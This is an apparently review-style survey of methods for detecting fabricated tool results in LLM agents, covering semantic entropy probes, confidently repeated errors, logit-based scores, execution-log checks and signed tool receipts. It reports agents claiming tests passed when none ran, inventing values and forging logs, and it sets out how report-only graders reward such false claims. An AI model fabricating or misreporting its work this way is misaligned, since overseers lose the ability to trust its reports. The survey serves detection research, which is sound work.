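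Later layers generally gave better results for short answers, while the best layers for full sentences were more often in the middle. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the last layers mostly determine the next token, which in a sentence often depends on grammar. Some of the high scores are less impressive because BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different meanings. A probe on a weak model could therefore score well on BioASQ just by recognising the type of question.

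These values measure agreement with semantic entropy, not with the truth, so even a perfect probe would miss errors that a model repeats consistently, as semantic entropy does. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy itself.

In another experiment, closer to an agent's situation, Kossen and colleagues trained a probe for Llama 2 7B only on TriviaQA questions without passages, then tested it on questions accompanied by a passage containing the answer. The passage raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates, which had clustered around 0.9 without the passage, also fell. A probe that responds this way to a source in the context might also respond to whether a tool has returned a usable value. However, the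 experiment did not include a passage that looked relevant but lacked the answer, which would be closer to a corrupted or redacted payload.

### Comparison with probes trained on correctness

The main alternative is the label-trained probe, which learns from answers marked right or wrong. Kossen and colleagues compared how well the two predict wrong answers. When the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, neither was clearly better. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the average difference ranged from 2.8 points of AUROC in favour of semantic entropy probes to 2.0 points against them. However, label-trained probes scored higher in most layers of Llama 2 7B on every dataset except NQ Open.

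On datasets that neither had seen in training, semantic entropy probes beat label-trained probes in all six combinations, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. One possible reason is that a label-trained probe learns which subjects the model handles well in one dataset, which helps little with another. Semantic entropy was also easier to predict from the hidden states than correctness was, which supports the original reasoning that uncertainty is more internal to the model.

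This advantage could help with the varied tools and tasks of agents, but the result shows transfer only among four datasets of factual questions, not to agents' work. Sampling also remained more accurate than either probe on unseen datasets.

### What later tests found

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families. They trained both kinds of probe on hidden states from the end of the prompt and measured how well each method predicted wrong answers. The average AUROC values were:

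| Dataset | Ten samples | Semantic entropy probe | Label-trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| BioASQ | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| MedicalQA | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 |

The results confirm that a single hidden state contains useful information about errors and that sampling captures more of it. They are less favourable to semantic entropy probes than the original study, because label-trained probes lead by about five points on two of the three datasets. Phillips and colleagues tested each probe only on the dataset it was trained on, so they did not examine the claim about unseen tasks. Each test set had only 150 questions, and results varied widely between models. For Ministral 8B, the semantic entropy probe scored 0.798 on BioASQ and 0.539 on MedicalQA, the latter barely better than guessing.

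Combining the two probes' scores still takes only one pass, and on TriviaQA it averaged about 0.82 over the four models, almost the same as using ten samples.

Code is a harder case. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, built semantic entropy probes for three small models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. They grouped sampled programs by behavior, since programs that look different can behave identically. They also replaced the logistic regression with a small neural network. Its AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.89, but these values warrant some caution because the paper reports one probe's accuracy as 0.68 in a table and 0.96 in the text.

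The probe's score correlated only weakly with whether the code passed its tests, with coefficients between −0.20 and −0.48 depending on the model. Rakasi and colleagues then had each model rewrite its program whenever the probe's score indicated high uncertainty. On 31 test problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, rewriting lowered the pass rate of all three models by 3 to 10 percentage points, though a 3-point drop is only one problem. On a harder benchmark with 155 tasks, rewriting lowered the pass rate for two models and raised it for the third.

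Running the tests and rewriting the code until it passed raised the success rate in every case, by 6 to 26 points. Part of that gain follows from the setup, because success was also measured by passing the tests. The weak correlation is less of a problem for judging a coding agent's reports, because whether a program is correct is a separate question from whether the agent invented a test result. A model could be unsure of its code and still report the test output faithfully.

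In the preprint *SEReDeEP*, Wang (2025) applied the probes to answers based on retrieved documents, which resemble answers based on tool results. The method runs a probe on each token of the answer and on the parts of the documents that the model attends to most, then compares the scores. It also measures how much the probe's score changes when the hidden state passes through the part of each layer thought to store facts from training. Wang claims accuracy gains of 3% to 10% over an earlier detector that did not use semantic entropy. Wang also says that semantic entropy probes keep over 90% of the accuracy of sampling, but Kossen and colleagues do not report that figure.

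### A probe on a web-search agent

An agent often passes its results to another program or model, which may be unable to tell how uncertain they were. Shi, Zhang and colleagues call this problem confidence laundering in their June 2026 position paper, *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*. By their definition, it occurs when "a fragile upstream decision is packaged as a clean symbolic or executable artifact" and so becomes easier to over-trust. The artifact might be a search query, a completed form field or a fluent answer.

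An agent choosing between three search queries might give them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, or of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The entropy is 0.23 in the first case and 1.10 in the second, but if the agent always sends the most likely query, it sends the same one in both cases. No check that uses only the query's text can tell the two cases apart. A probe on the hidden states might, because those states are computed before the query is chosen.

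Shi and colleagues tested whether hidden states preserve this information in an agent, using a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 600 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several sources. The model received only the question and had to write a search query, read the titles and snippets that a web search returned, and answer from them. They sampled 20 runs per question, grouped the final answers by meaning and labelled each question as high or low uncertainty. The answers to each question fell into about eight groups on average.

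They then trained logistic regressions and small neural networks to predict the label from hidden states at layers 7, 14 and 28, taken while the model was answering. They describe the AUROC as strong and find that it rises with depth, but they give the values for each layer only in a chart. The pattern agrees with Kossen and colleagues' results for short answers.

A further experiment tested how well the next component could recover the uncertainty label from different kinds of information:

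| What the next component received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.618 | 0.703 |
| The answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 | 0.767 |
| The answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 0.792 |
| The answer and information from the hidden state | 0.874 | 0.893 |

The hidden state clearly helps, but the accuracy figures are less impressive than the AUROC values. By the paper's strictest definition, about 79% of the 600 questions are highly uncertain. If the test questions had a similar mix, a component that always answered "uncertain" would match the accuracy of the description in words and beat the first two conditions.

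In this experiment, the next component only had to predict whether the first agent was uncertain. Shi and colleagues also tested several models with and without an uncertainty signal, and the signal reduced overconfidence in all of them. Neither result shows that passing on the hidden state makes an agent's final work more accurate.

The study is the closest test yet of these probes on an agent that uses a tool. It supports the claim that they can recover semantic entropy after a real search result has entered the context, but not much more. The labels record whether answers varied, not whether the agent invented anything. The experiment also used only one small model and one dataset. Shi and colleagues chose that model because a stronger one might show little uncertainty on most of the questions. That would leave a probe with few uncertain cases to learn from, and the agents that companies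 use today are far stronger.

### Why a probe would suit tool results

A probe doesn't need to repeat an action, and it works even when the agent runs at temperature 0, because the model computes hidden states with or without sampling. Kossen and colleagues trained their probes on hidden states from the model's most likely answer, which is roughly what an agent produces at temperature 0.

A probe's most attractive feature is that it can run after a tool's reply has been processed but before the model writes its report. If the account tool has returned "#Zx!!", the probe could give a high score at the last token before the report. The software could then retry the tool or tell the model to report a failure, and the user would never see an invented balance. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) offers some related support. It found that a linear probe could predict from an agent's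 hidden states whether a task required a tool, even when the agent failed to act on that information.

A score taken before the agent writes its report describes only the agent's situation. In the earlier example, the six honest reports and the four with invented balances would all have the same early score. A high early score is therefore a good reason to pause the agent but poor evidence that a particular report is false.

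A probe can also score every step of a long task. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) describes a classifier that scores each tool call using the hidden states from the pass that produced it. If the score is too high, the software can block the call, ask the user to confirm it, choose a fallback or prompt the model again. That classifier is trained on labels, but a semantic entropy probe could take its place. In the flight-booking case, such a check might have stopped the agent before it created the calendar events.

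### What stands in the way

A probe needs the model's hidden states, which makers of proprietary models do not normally give customers. A company that builds an agent on Claude or GPT could therefore use a probe only if Anthropic or OpenAI ran it. Sampling needs only text, and it can be done with less compute. With four samples per question, the Bayesian estimator of Ciosek and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.754 for Llama 2 on questions from Natural Questions, the source of NQ Open, but this estimator also needs token probabilities.

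Hidden states can be hard to get even from open models. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) trained label-based probes on 18 models, but vLLM, the fast software used to run them, gave access only to the last layer's hidden states. Getting the other layers' states required feeding each finished prompt and response through a second version of the model. This takes less compute than writing ten new answers, but it removes the advantage of using a pass that has already happened, and a warning would come only after the text was complete.

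Each model also needs its own probe. Hidden states differ in length between models, from 3,072 to 8,192 numbers in the original study, and even hidden states of the same length may encode information differently. An operator who switches models, or retrains one, would have to repeat the sampling and find the best layers again. This is manageable because it requires no human labelling, but the old probe could give misleading scores until the new one is ready.

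The largest uncertainty is whether a probe trained on short questions works on an agent's transcript, which may contain thousands of tokens of code, error messages and earlier tool results. Kossen and colleagues did not test probes on anything similar. The threshold between high and low entropy also depends on the training questions and may be wrong for an agent, whose honest reports often just copy a value. For long reports, the entropy scores used for training would have to be computed for each claim, as they are with sampling.

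An operator could avoid much of this by training the probe on the agent's own work. The operator would stop the agent at many points just after a tool returns its output, sample ten reports from each point with that output held fixed, and compute the semantic entropy of each set of ten. Researchers could try this with the two open gpt-oss models on the benchmark from Sethi and colleagues, once it includes working tools.

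## The case against uncertainty signals: fabrications repeated with confidence

A probe trained on an agent's own reports learns to predict which reports would change if the agent wrote them again. This helps detect fabrications only if they vary more than honest reports, and some may hardly vary at all. In a low-entropy fabrication, the model repeats the same meaning in nearly every sample. Critics of uncertainty signals argue that agents are likely to produce such fabrications, and that neither sampling nor a semantic entropy probe can catch them.

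### Why agreement hides a false report

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to run a test suite, and a detector samples the agent's report ten times.

| What happened | The ten samples | Semantic entropy | Correct label for a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests ran and passed | "All tests pass", ten times | 0 | Low |
| No tests ran | "All tests pass", ten times | 0 | Low |
| No tests ran | "All tests pass" nine times, "I could not run the tests" once | 0.33 | Depends on the threshold |
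| No tests ran | Ten different counts of passed and failed tests | 2.30 | High |

The true report and the unanimous false one both score 0, so any threshold flags both or neither. If a set contained only these two kinds of report, every fabricated report would tie with every honest one, and AUROC would be 0.5.

Better estimates of the entropy don't help detect a fabrication that every sample repeats. When the samples form only one group, its weight is its probability divided by itself, which is 1, so semantic entropy computed from token probabilities is also 0. The Bayesian estimator of Ciosek and colleagues gives a positive number after ten samples that agree, but there is no reason to expect a higher number when the shared answer is false.

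Fabrications are also hard to detect when nearly all samples agree. If one sample in ten disagrees, the score is 0.33, which would fall below many thresholds. The disagreeing sample may not appear at all. If a model claims success 95% of the time, all ten samples will claim success in about 60% of cases (0.95¹⁰).

The fabrication can look safer than an honest report. Suppose the tests time out, and an honest agent reports the timeout in six samples but says only that the tests could not run in four others. If the detector puts these in separate groups, the honest agent has a semantic entropy of 0.67, while an agent that claims success in every sample has 0. *From Tokens to Semantics* reports a mild case of this reversal in question answering. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.454 on SQuAD with GPT-4.1-mini, so it ranked wrong answers as slightly safer than right ones.

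A semantic entropy probe misses the same fabrications as semantic entropy because its training labels come from that measure. When a model repeats the same false report in every sample, semantic entropy is low, so "low" is the correct prediction for the probe. The more accurately the probe predicts semantic entropy, the more reliably it passes the false report. A probe trained on labels for whether reports are true does not have this built-in limit, but it can succeed only if the hidden states still contain information that the report is false.

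A model is more likely to repeat the same fabrication across samples when it invents a test report than when it invents an account balance, because a test suite has only a few plausible overall results. Relayed fabrications are probably the most consistent, since the agent only copies a string.

### How training could produce confident fabrications

Language models first learn to predict text that includes many program logs. Suppose that 95 of every 100 logs following a certain test command end with every test passing. A model that matches those frequencies gives that ending a probability of 0.95, with an entropy of 0.20 nats, whether or not anyone has run the command this time.

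Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Semantic Energy* that entropy compares an answer only with the other answers the model might have given. It measures the risk of error properly only if the training text matches the world and the model matches the training text, and they argue that neither condition holds.

Reinforcement learning can make the habit much stronger. In this kind of training, the model writes an output, a grader scores it, and the training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Consider a grader that sees only the final report, and a model that can write one of two reports after a test run that never took place. It writes "passed" with probability *p* and earns 1, or writes "did not run" and earns 0. The expected reward is therefore *p*. If the model computes *p* as σ(θ), where σ is the logistic function from the probe formula and θ is a number that training adjusts,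 then

d*p*/dθ = *p*(1 − *p*)

This is positive for every *p* between 0 and 1, so training on the expected reward keeps raising *p*. If *p* rises from 0.7 to 0.99, the entropy of the report falls from 0.61 to 0.06, and the chance that all ten samples claim success rises from 3% to 90%. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the tests ran. Training would lower *p* if the grader checked for a test run and rewarded the honest report when there was none.

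Graders in practice may catch some false claims and give some credit for honesty. Let *q* be the probability that a false "passed" gets past the grader, and let *r* be the reward for an honest "did not run". The expected reward becomes

*pq* + (1 − *p*)*r*

This is a straight line in *p*, so the best value of *p* is 1 if *q* is larger than *r*, and 0 if it is smaller. If admitting failure earns nothing, the false claim earns more on average however rarely it succeeds, just as students should guess in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Similarly, a model that invents values and is rewarded only for the right number does best by always giving its most likely guess, which would remove the variation that sampling-based detectors rely on.

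Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which stops *p* short of 1. If the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ), and *p*₀ is the starting probability, then training with a reward of 1 for "passed" and 0 otherwise has its optimum at

*p*/(1 − *p*) = [*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)] · e^(1/β)

If *p* starts at 0.7, a penalty strength β of 1 raises it to 0.86, with an entropy of 0.40, while a β of 0.27 raises it to 0.99. The strength of the penalty could therefore determine whether a sampling detector still works.

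These calculations show that training could produce low-entropy fabrications, but not that it has. Transluce's similar explanation for o3's false claims is also untested. Ma and colleagues also cite work that uses reinforcement learning to minimise a model's entropy directly. Such training could make false answers more uniform along with true ones, but its effect on tool reports is unknown. The available measurements come from question answering and concern instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good replies.

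### Certain errors on questions the model can answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, tested whether a model can be certain of a wrong answer when it is able to give the right one. A model that has learned a falsehood might well be certain of it, so they excluded questions that the model could not answer. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, repeated the test with more prompts and added a check on their definition of knowledge. Both studies used questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions without supporting passages. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, before and after instruction tuning.

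The procedure has three stages:

1. The model answers each question six times, once by taking the most likely token at every step and five times at temperature 0.5. It counts as knowing the answer if all six match the reference exactly.
2. The model sees each known question again under a different opening text. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, a student named Bob answers test questions and only needs to pass.
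3. If the model's most likely answer is now wrong, the case is an error despite knowledge, and the researchers measure how certain the model was.

In *HACK*, the three base models were right all six times on about 66% of the TriviaQA questions and about 32% of those from Natural Questions. They were wrong all six times on nearly all the rest, so the division between known and unknown questions was fairly clean. Under the new prompts, they missed 4% to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions and 7% to 14% of the known Natural Questions. Even a prompt asking for truthful and "meticulously accurate" responses led Llama to change its correct answer for Greenland's national animal, the polar bear, to the Arctic fox.

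#### Checking that the model knew

Giving the right answer six times is only indirect evidence of knowledge, so *HACK* adds a test based on steering, which changes a model's hidden states while it runs. The researchers average the hidden states for correct answers, subtract the average for errors, and add a multiple of the difference to the model's state:

*E*′ = *E* + α(*F* − *H*)

Here *E* is the original state, *F* and *H* are the averages for correct answers and errors, and α, set to 5, controls the strength. This adds no new facts, so it should mainly correct errors on questions whose answers the model already has.

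On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions whose answers the model knew, compared with 5% to 7% of the errors on questions whose answers it didn't know. This gap supports dividing the errors into these two groups. However, about four in five of the errors on known questions remained, so the test is better evidence about the groups as a whole than about any single error.

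#### How many of the errors were certain

Both studies measure certainty in three ways. They take the probability of the first token of the answer, the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and the semantic entropy of ten samples at temperature 1. For each measure, they choose the threshold *t* that minimises

(wrong answers with certainty above *t*) + (right answers with certainty below *t*)

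This step uses equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Errors are rare in the natural mix, so using that mix would lower the threshold and count more errors as certain. The equal mix therefore biases the test against the finding.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* puts 10% to 40% of the errors despite knowledge above the threshold. In *HACK*, the averages range from 9% to 43% depending on the model, dataset and measure. The results for Mistral show how the measures differ:

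| Share of errors made with certainty | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, instruction-tuned | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 17.6% | 22.4% | 39.6% | 28.7% |
| Gap between top two tokens | 18.1% | 21.8% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2% | 22.8% | 20.0% | 31.2% |

Simhi and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models are less well calibrated than base models, so their certainty is a poorer guide to whether they are right. Their main evidence is that about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned model's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. They note that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 also found poor calibration after such training.

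The table's results are more mixed because each model has its own threshold. On Natural Questions, tuning lowered the share of high-certainty errors according to both token measures. The share rose by more than ten percentage points on both datasets when certainty was measured by semantic entropy. That increase fits the worry about training, but the evidence comes from one model family and doesn't cover reinforcement learning on agents' tasks.

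The problem persisted in a larger model, as Gemma 2 27B made its errors with about as much certainty as the 9B version, or slightly more. All these models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the models that run agents today.

When Simhi and colleagues sampled from Mistral at temperature 0.5 instead of 1, even more of its errors counted as certain under semantic entropy, as expected. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to 0.988 and 0.012, which cuts the entropy from 0.33 to 0.07.

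#### Weaknesses in the labels

Some of the high-certainty errors reported in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* may be correct answers that were marked wrong. The paper prints six examples, one from each model, and several are clear mistakes. Mistral-Instruct, for instance, named J.K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter book, with a probability of 0.99 and a semantic entropy of practically 0. But another model was marked wrong for answering "species richness" when asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, which is the standard term. A third was marked wrong for naming Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*, a part she played in the 2018 remake.

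Correct answers mislabelled as errors would inflate the share of errors made with certainty, since a model is likely to be certain when it is right. Simhi and colleagues filtered out synonyms and near matches, which removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors. In *HACK*, they also checked a random sample of 40 errors by hand and found only one that was essentially correct. That sample was drawn from all errors, though, and mislabelled answers may be more common among those made with certainty.

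High-certainty errors recur across prompts more often than chance would predict, so they are not just noise. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* measures the overlap between these errors under the child's prompt and under the Bob prompt as the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either. With certainty measured by semantic entropy, the overlap was between 7% and 27%, compared with 3% to 11% for random sets of errors of the same size. Still, most high-certainty errors under one prompt were not high-certainty errors under the other. Sampling the same prompt again would miss them, but rewording it might expose some.

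#### What the probes caught

*HACK* also tests methods that make a model decline to answer when an error seems likely, and scores them on the certain errors alone. If *C* is the set of certain errors and *M* is the set of errors that a method prevents, the score is

|*M* ∩ *C*| / |*C*|

On Natural Questions, prompts that told the model to reflect on its answer scored lowest, followed by methods based on certainty. The certainty methods did well on errors overall but much worse on errors the model made with high certainty. This is partly because those errors were selected for high certainty, which makes them hard to detect for any method that looks for low certainty.

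Probes trained on labeled examples did better. They were logistic regressions on the last token's hidden state at layer 15, and they scored only slightly lower on errors the model made with certainty than on errors in general. When the researchers increased high-certainty errors to 65% of the training examples, the probe beat the existing methods by 1% to 5%. The researchers describe the gain as slight and the problem as unsolved.

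Other probes, trained to distinguish correct answers from errors a model makes despite having the relevant knowledge, also transferred well between types of prompt. Their accuracy on an unseen prompt type was within five percentage points of their accuracy on the type they were trained on. Transfer between models looks less promising. When two models both had the relevant knowledge, their errors had an overlap of only 0.09 to 0.16, so examples from one model may not represent another's errors well.

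#### From trivia to tool reports

These studies show that a model can be certain and wrong, but the errors they examine differ from most fabricated tool results. A model that invents an account balance, for example, never had the real one. *HACK* calls an error made with certainty but without knowledge an "uninformed guess". Neither paper reports how common such guesses are, though that figure matters most for an invented balance.

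A false claim that tests passed is closer to the errors that Simhi and colleagues studied, because the model's transcript shows that no tests ran. But that information is in the context, while both studies tested facts that the model had learned in training. Their results therefore support the claim that confident fabrications are possible, and do not estimate how common they are among tool reports.

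### Repairing the score with logits

Ma and colleagues measured the zero-entropy failure directly. They sampled several answers to each question from Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B, using TriviaQA and CSQA, a set of factual questions in Chinese. They then looked separately at the questions for which every answer had the same meaning. Many of these unanimous answers were wrong:

| Model and dataset | Unanimous answers that were wrong | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, Semantic Energy |
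|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CSQA | 44% | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 25% | 0.500 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, CSQA | 23% | 0.500 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 14% | 0.500 | 0.658 |

Ma and colleagues propose a replacement, Semantic Energy, which uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between scores, so logits of 12 and 8 give two tokens the same probabilities (0.982 and 0.018) as logits of 4 and 0. Ma and colleagues argue that the overall level of the logits, which the conversion discards, is informative, because research on image classifiers and other models found higher logits for inputs that resembled the training data.

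The method groups the sampled answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does. It then takes the negative of each chosen token's logit as that token's energy, averages over the tokens of each answer, and adds up the averages within a group. For a group *C* from *n* samples, where answer *i* has *T*ᵢ tokens with logits *z*ᵢₜ, the score is

*U*(*C*) = (1/*n*) Σ_{i in C} (1/*T*ᵢ) Σ_t (−*z*ᵢₜ)

A lower energy means a more reliable answer. When all the samples agree, the score is the average energy, so two unanimous answers can still receive different scores.

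Over all questions, Semantic Energy raised AUROC by 3 to 6 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B on CSQA, for example, AUROC rose from 71.6% to 76.1%. On the unanimous questions, where semantic entropy does no better than guessing, the average gain was more than 13 points. That signal is still far too weak to act on alone, because a threshold that accepted 95% of the correct unanimous answers would also have accepted 80% to 88% of the wrong ones.

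Ma and colleagues say that the method is not a complete solution, because the usual training loss does not fix the size of the logits. The logits behave like energies only because of side effects of how developers initialise and regularise models. Ma and colleagues suggest that models may need a different training loss to represent gaps in their knowledge accurately.

If high logits reflect familiar material, a stock sentence in a tool report, such as "All tests pass", could receive high logits whether or not it is true. Semantic Energy might then detect an invented reading from an obscure instrument more reliably than a false claim of success. Most proprietary models do not expose logits, so only their developers could test this.

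### Combining token and semantic signals

*From Tokens to Semantics*, by a team at the bank BNY, uses only sampled text and the log-probabilities of its tokens, which some commercial interfaces provide. The team tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets, including financial questions, handwritten cheques and summaries of invented financial documents. Among questions that led to a hallucination, the share whose samples all fell into one group ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on the financial summaries.

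The 99% probably overstates how often the models repeated exactly the same falsehood. The team grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), not by testing whether each answer entails the other. Two summaries that differ in one figure can have very similar embeddings. On the cheques, a misread digit could change the amount without moving the answer to another group.

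GPT-5.4's results suggest that grouping answers by meaning hid useful variation among the samples. On the cheques, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.500, but a measure that kept the degree of similarity between answers reached 0.774 using the same samples. On the financial summaries, the AUROCs were 0.492 and 0.750. A detector for account balances should therefore compare the amounts exactly.

The team's simplest repair, TopK, needs no training labels. It adds two quantities:

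*U* = (average entropy of the most likely next tokens) + (variance between samples in average token log-probability)

A model can give the same answer ten times and still be uncertain about one digit or year each time, and TopK can detect that uncertainty. Gated, another of the team's methods, uses semantic entropy when the samples form several groups and a classifier based on token features when they form only one. Stacked trains a classifier on both kinds of signal for every question. The study also includes an existing method, CoCoA, which multiplies the uncertainty of one answer by its average difference in meaning from the others. If all the samples have the same meaning, the product is 0, so CoCoA, like semantic entropy, misses a fabrication repeated in every sample.

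For GPT-4.1-mini, the AUROC values on five of the datasets were:

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | TopK | Stacked (spectral version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.508 | 0.747 | 0.756 |
| SQuAD | 0.454 | 0.451 | 0.762 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.481 | 0.600 | 0.740 |
| Financial summaries | 0.504 | 0.611 | 0.569 |
| AmbigQA | 0.631 | 0.637 | 0.560 |

Some of these gains are large, but they may not carry over to other tasks. On SQuAD, the strongest predictor was response length, which may reflect the dataset's format. Stacked and Gated also need labelled hallucinations from the domain where they will run, so they lack the main practical advantage of semantic entropy. Across 26 combinations of model and dataset, Stacked led or tied in 11 and came within 0.05 of the best method in 20. On every dataset, the leading method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one competitor's.

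The financial summaries are the closest of the seven datasets to a tool report, because the model has the correct information in its context and misstates it. They were also among the hardest. The highest score from any of the 13 methods was only 0.521 with GPT-5.1 and 0.523 with Llama. GPT-5.4 was the exception, with graded similarity reaching 0.750.

When all the samples fell into one group, TopK was typically higher for hallucinations than for correct answers on six of the seven datasets. But between 21% and 56% of those hallucinations scored below the median correct answer, compared with about 50% for an uninformative score. *From Tokens to Semantics* concludes that both signals can fail when a model repeats a hallucination with the same meaning and high token confidence. In the reward example, training that raises the probability of "passed" to 0.99 produces this combination because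 it removes the disagreement between samples and most of the uncertainty about the decisive word.

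## The case for checking the execution record instead

If no tests ran, the execution record contains no test run, however confident the model's report that they passed. Some researchers therefore propose comparing each report with the execution record instead of measuring the model's uncertainty.

Checking the execution record also avoids most of the practical obstacles to sampling and probes. It needs no extra samples, hidden states or new training for each model, so a company can use it with a proprietary model as long as its own software runs the tools. It can also be fast. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, timed a rule-based monitor at about 7 microseconds per task, compared with 3.6 seconds for the model's own work.

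### What a program can compare

A program can look up whether a tool ran, which arguments it received, and whether an action changed the final state of the system. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) defines checks for all three. The program can confirm that a call took place by reading the log entry that the claim cites, but to confirm that a call never took place, it has to search every call in the log.

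These checks would catch many of the fabrications described earlier, such as a claim that tests passed when the log contains no test run, or the $686 refund that the database had no record of. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, the language model that graded the runs noticed the missing employee handbook by reading the arguments of the email call.

The log must come from the software that runs the tools, since some agents forge evidence. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes that this software issue a signed receipt for every call. The signature covers the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the input and output. If an agent cites a receipt that doesn't exist, it invented the call. If it reports five results and the receipt records three, the agent's count is wrong. A fake terminal log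 would have no valid receipt if the agent could not access the signing key.

### Results reported without any call

Gurram measured how often agents report a tool's result when no tool ran. Thirteen models, none of them current, handled requests with simulated tools for tasks such as managing calendars and looking up the weather. An answer counts as fabricated if the log shows that the agent obtained no tool output and the final answer still asserts a result or action that depends on a tool. Refusals, empty answers, unfilled placeholders and statements of intent don't count.

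The share of runs that met both conditions ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 38.5%. These rates depend heavily on the software around the models. Each model wrote its next action and its final answer as lines of text, and if both appeared in one output, the software accepted the answer and never ran the action. In 462 of the 469 proprietary-model runs in which no call ran, the model wrote a call and then a result in the same output, so the task ended before the call could run.

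Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with a dedicated tool-calling interface. Gurram suggests rejecting any final answer that follows an unexecuted action, which would prevent many of these fabrications without a detector.

The simulated tools might also have made the models fabricate more, so Gurram gave four OpenAI models the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter. The models fabricated in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −5.6 to +1.2 percentage points, within the 10-point margin Gurram set in advance. The exception was GPT-4.1, whose rate fell from 23.8% to 15.0%. Most differences between paired runs arose before any tool ran, when the model decided whether to call one, so they probably reflect ordinary variation.

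No human has yet checked the rule's verdicts, and Gurram calls the comparisons with language-model judges provisional. As the judge, GPT-4.1-mini agreed with 96.4% of the rule's flags. But the rule found only 66.3% of the cases the judge considered fabricated, so the published rates are lower bounds.

Human labels for a related question show how hard it is to spot an invented result without the log. Three annotators marked 100 answers as right or wrong. They agreed closely, but they had only a description of each task, not the correct tool output. Gurram's validator, a program that compares each run with the correct calls and outputs, gave a verdict that differed from the annotators' majority on 18 of the 85 answers it could check. A review of those 18 supported the program in 16 cases and the annotators in none. In eight of them, the agent had run no tool and described a plausible result.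 Only one person did the review, so it is better evidence that the annotators missed invented results than that the program is accurate.

### What agents do with faulty data

When an agent calls a tool, the log contains an output, but the output may be wrong. Kaynar and colleagues built a test environment called RetryRealistic to study such cases. It gives agents eight tools that work on real files, SQLite databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each of the 30 tasks has a known answer and an alternative route if the first one fails. The minimum number of tool calls ranges from two to seven, depending on the task. The software injects a fault at a chosen call. Temporary faults clear on half of retries, while persistent faults never clear.

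Four agents completed 2,100 runs with a fault assigned. Claude Opus 5.5 graded each final answer as correct, an honest failure or a fabrication, meaning a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact. This definition of fabrication is broader than a fabricated tool result, because it also covers mistakes made with genuine data.

Fabrications ended 25.9% of runs with Llama 3.1 8B, 19.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5, 18.7% with Llama 3.1 70B and 5.5% with DeepSeek-V4, or 17.3% overall. The rate also varied with the type of fault:

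| Fault | On retry | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | Degraded again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Same corruption | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Always fails | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Half succeed | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Half succeed | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | Always fails | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
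| Program exits with an error | Always fails | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | Always fails | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Half succeed | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

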